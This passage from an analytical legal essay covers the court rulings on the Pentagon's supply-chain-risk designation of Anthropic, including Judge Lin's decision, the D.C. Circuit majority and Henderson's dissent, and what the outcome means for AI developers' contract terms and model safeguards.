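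Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. Publicly labeling a company a national-security threat damages its reputation and takes away its right to compete for federal work, so the government must first show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond, unless there is an emergency. The government had shown no emergency, and Anthropic learned the basis for its designation only after it sued. Lin thought the company could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access if someone had asked.

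Finally, the designation did not fit section 3252. Congress wrote the law against hostile actors who secretly tamper with military systems, and Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms bears no resemblance to that. The Pentagon had also skipped safeguards in the law and its own regulations. Hegseth's letters to Congress were supposed to discuss milder measures and explain why they would not work, but they only asserted that none were available. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from the man negotiating the contract. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

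Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, report that Lin entered final judgment for Anthropic and vacated the designation. She did not order the Pentagon to use Claude, and said it remained free to choose its AI supplier. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling: no bad motive needed

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court already treated Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation in that order,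 whose text appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

The same three judges decided the case on 25 September. Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Neomi Rao, and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority argued roughly as follows, according to Bot Mutiny and Stanciuc.

1. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function.
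2. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing things the company wants to prevent.
3. This counts as manipulation even if the company means well, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".
4. Anthropic can't change the copies already installed, but the Pentagon will need newer ones. It "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".
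5. Anthropic shapes each new version through training, so the risk returns with every upgrade.

The fourth step is the strongest, because a customer that needs regular replacement models depends on whoever trains them. Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that the President and the Secretary of War must weigh such risks.

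The third step is much more doubtful, because it covers almost anything a developer does to make a model safe. A model also denies its user a function when it refuses to explain how to make nerve gas or to delete a database without confirmation. If good intentions don't matter, either refusal could support a designation, and a developer would be protected mainly by the Secretary's good sense and by procedural rules that the majority applied leniently.

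The majority excused the lack of advance notice. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, the company responded, and Hegseth rejected the response on 3 June. The majority thought an earlier hearing would have changed nothing, since Anthropic had by then made its case and lost. It also accepted that Hegseth could reject milder alternatives and make "a clean break", avoiding a slow inquiry into every use of Claude by every main contractor.

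The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety as free speech, but it found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported more regulation of AI.

### Henderson's dissent

Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", Henderson concluded that it is about deliberate subversion and deception. Courts often interpret a word in a list by the words around it. If a sign bans "knives, guns and other weapons", a visitor may assume that walking sticks are allowed, even though a stick can be used as a weapon. She thought Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes.

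She also wrote that the company replacing Anthropic would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". A company that already sells to the Pentagon, directly or through contractors, can't easily leave when the department changes its terms. Anthropic was in that position, so a reply from the majority that a supplier can always decline to bid would not fully answer her.

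Henderson's reading seems better. The majority's reading makes the more specific words in the list almost unnecessary, since anyone who sabotages a product also manipulates it. It also lets the Pentagon use a power meant to keep saboteurs out to win disputes over contract terms. The Pentagon would have lost little under Henderson's reading, because it could still have stopped buying Claude and written its contracts to keep Claude out of other suppliers' products.

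### How two courts reached opposite results

The rulings differ partly because the statutes are worded differently. Section 3252 requires an adversary, while section 4713 mentions "any person". The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, so the rulings are compatible on what the statutes mean.

The two courts considered much the same events but disagreed about the Pentagon's motive and the need for advance notice, partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin had to judge the President's order to all agencies and Hegseth's boycott as well as a designation, and those orders came with insults. In the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic was challenging the section 4713 exclusion, which affected only the Pentagon's own supply chain. Viewed alone, an exclusion that follows the refusal of a contract term can look like a purchasing decision.

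The courts also differed in how far they trusted the government. Lin compared the government's stated reasons with its conduct. She noted that Michael had called a deal "very close" just after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, and that officials later discussed using the company's Mythos model for sensitive work. The D.C. Circuit mainly asked whether the Secretary had enough support for a prediction about security, and found that he did.

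Neither ruling is certain to last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the San Francisco case, the government had already appealed against Lin's preliminary order of March, and the parties had agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit before arguing that appeal.

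### What a developer can refuse, and what refusal can cost

For now, a developer may refuse an "any lawful use" clause, as even the government's supporters accept. Under Lin's ruling, the government can't punish the developer for saying publicly why it refused, but under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon can treat the refusal itself as grounds for keeping the developer out of its systems, including the products of other contractors. A careful official who wanted to punish a developer for its criticism would therefore cite only its refusal of the clause.

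A developer penalized by its own government can lose far more than the value of the contract. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year. The company estimated that the full set of penalties would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least twenty times the contract's annual value. Most of that loss would be business from other customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work.

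These are Anthropic's own estimates, and it had reason to make them large. The government pointed to reports that the company's revenue grew in the spring. Lin gave those reports little weight because her March order had already blocked most of the penalties by then. The surviving designation is narrower than the original threats. It keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, but a defence contractor should still be able to use it for unrelated work.

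A developer in a dispute with the Pentagon also has to deal with other departments, as Anthropic did when the Commerce Department restricted its newest models in June. A person familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that officials had never before indicated that they considered exporting the model a national-security threat. There is no public proof that the export order was connected to the contract dispute, but a company deciding whether to refuse the Pentagon would still have to consider that possibility. A company refusing a foreign army has less reason to worry about that country's commerce ministry.

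A government's many departments can also help a developer, because they want different things. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos in April, while the Pentagon was still defending its designation in court. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist in September despite comments by the commerce secretary. A government that needs a model badly enough may punish the developer and keep using the model. That gives the developer some bargaining power, but only while its model is better than the alternatives.

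### How other developers' terms have moved

Hegseth's January order means that any developer selling AI to the Pentagon must now expect a clause permitting all lawful uses. OpenAI has accepted "all lawful purposes", and it, Google and xAI had already lifted safeguards on unclassified systems. These changes also point towards fewer limits set by developers.

OpenAI did keep some safeguards, such as its classifiers and the separate agreement required for intelligence agencies. A developer can apparently still negotiate over how and where the Pentagon uses a model, as long as it doesn't claim the right to forbid a lawful use. The D.C. Circuit's reading makes even these safeguards less secure. A classifier that blocks an answer denies a function, so if relations soured, the Pentagon could make the same argument against OpenAI that it made against Anthropic.

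Others in the industry saw that the same could happen to them. The Clearinghouse lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in their personal capacities, and another from four technology trade associations. Trade groups told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in arguing for a rehearing, warned that other US companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

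A developer that can't safely insist on its own limits could ask Congress to enact them. They would then apply even under a contract that permits "any lawful use". If Congress barred agencies from searching the bulk data on Americans that they buy from brokers, the Pentagon could not avoid that limit by switching between Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. No company would have to refuse such searches, although someone would still have to check whether analysts were obeying the law.
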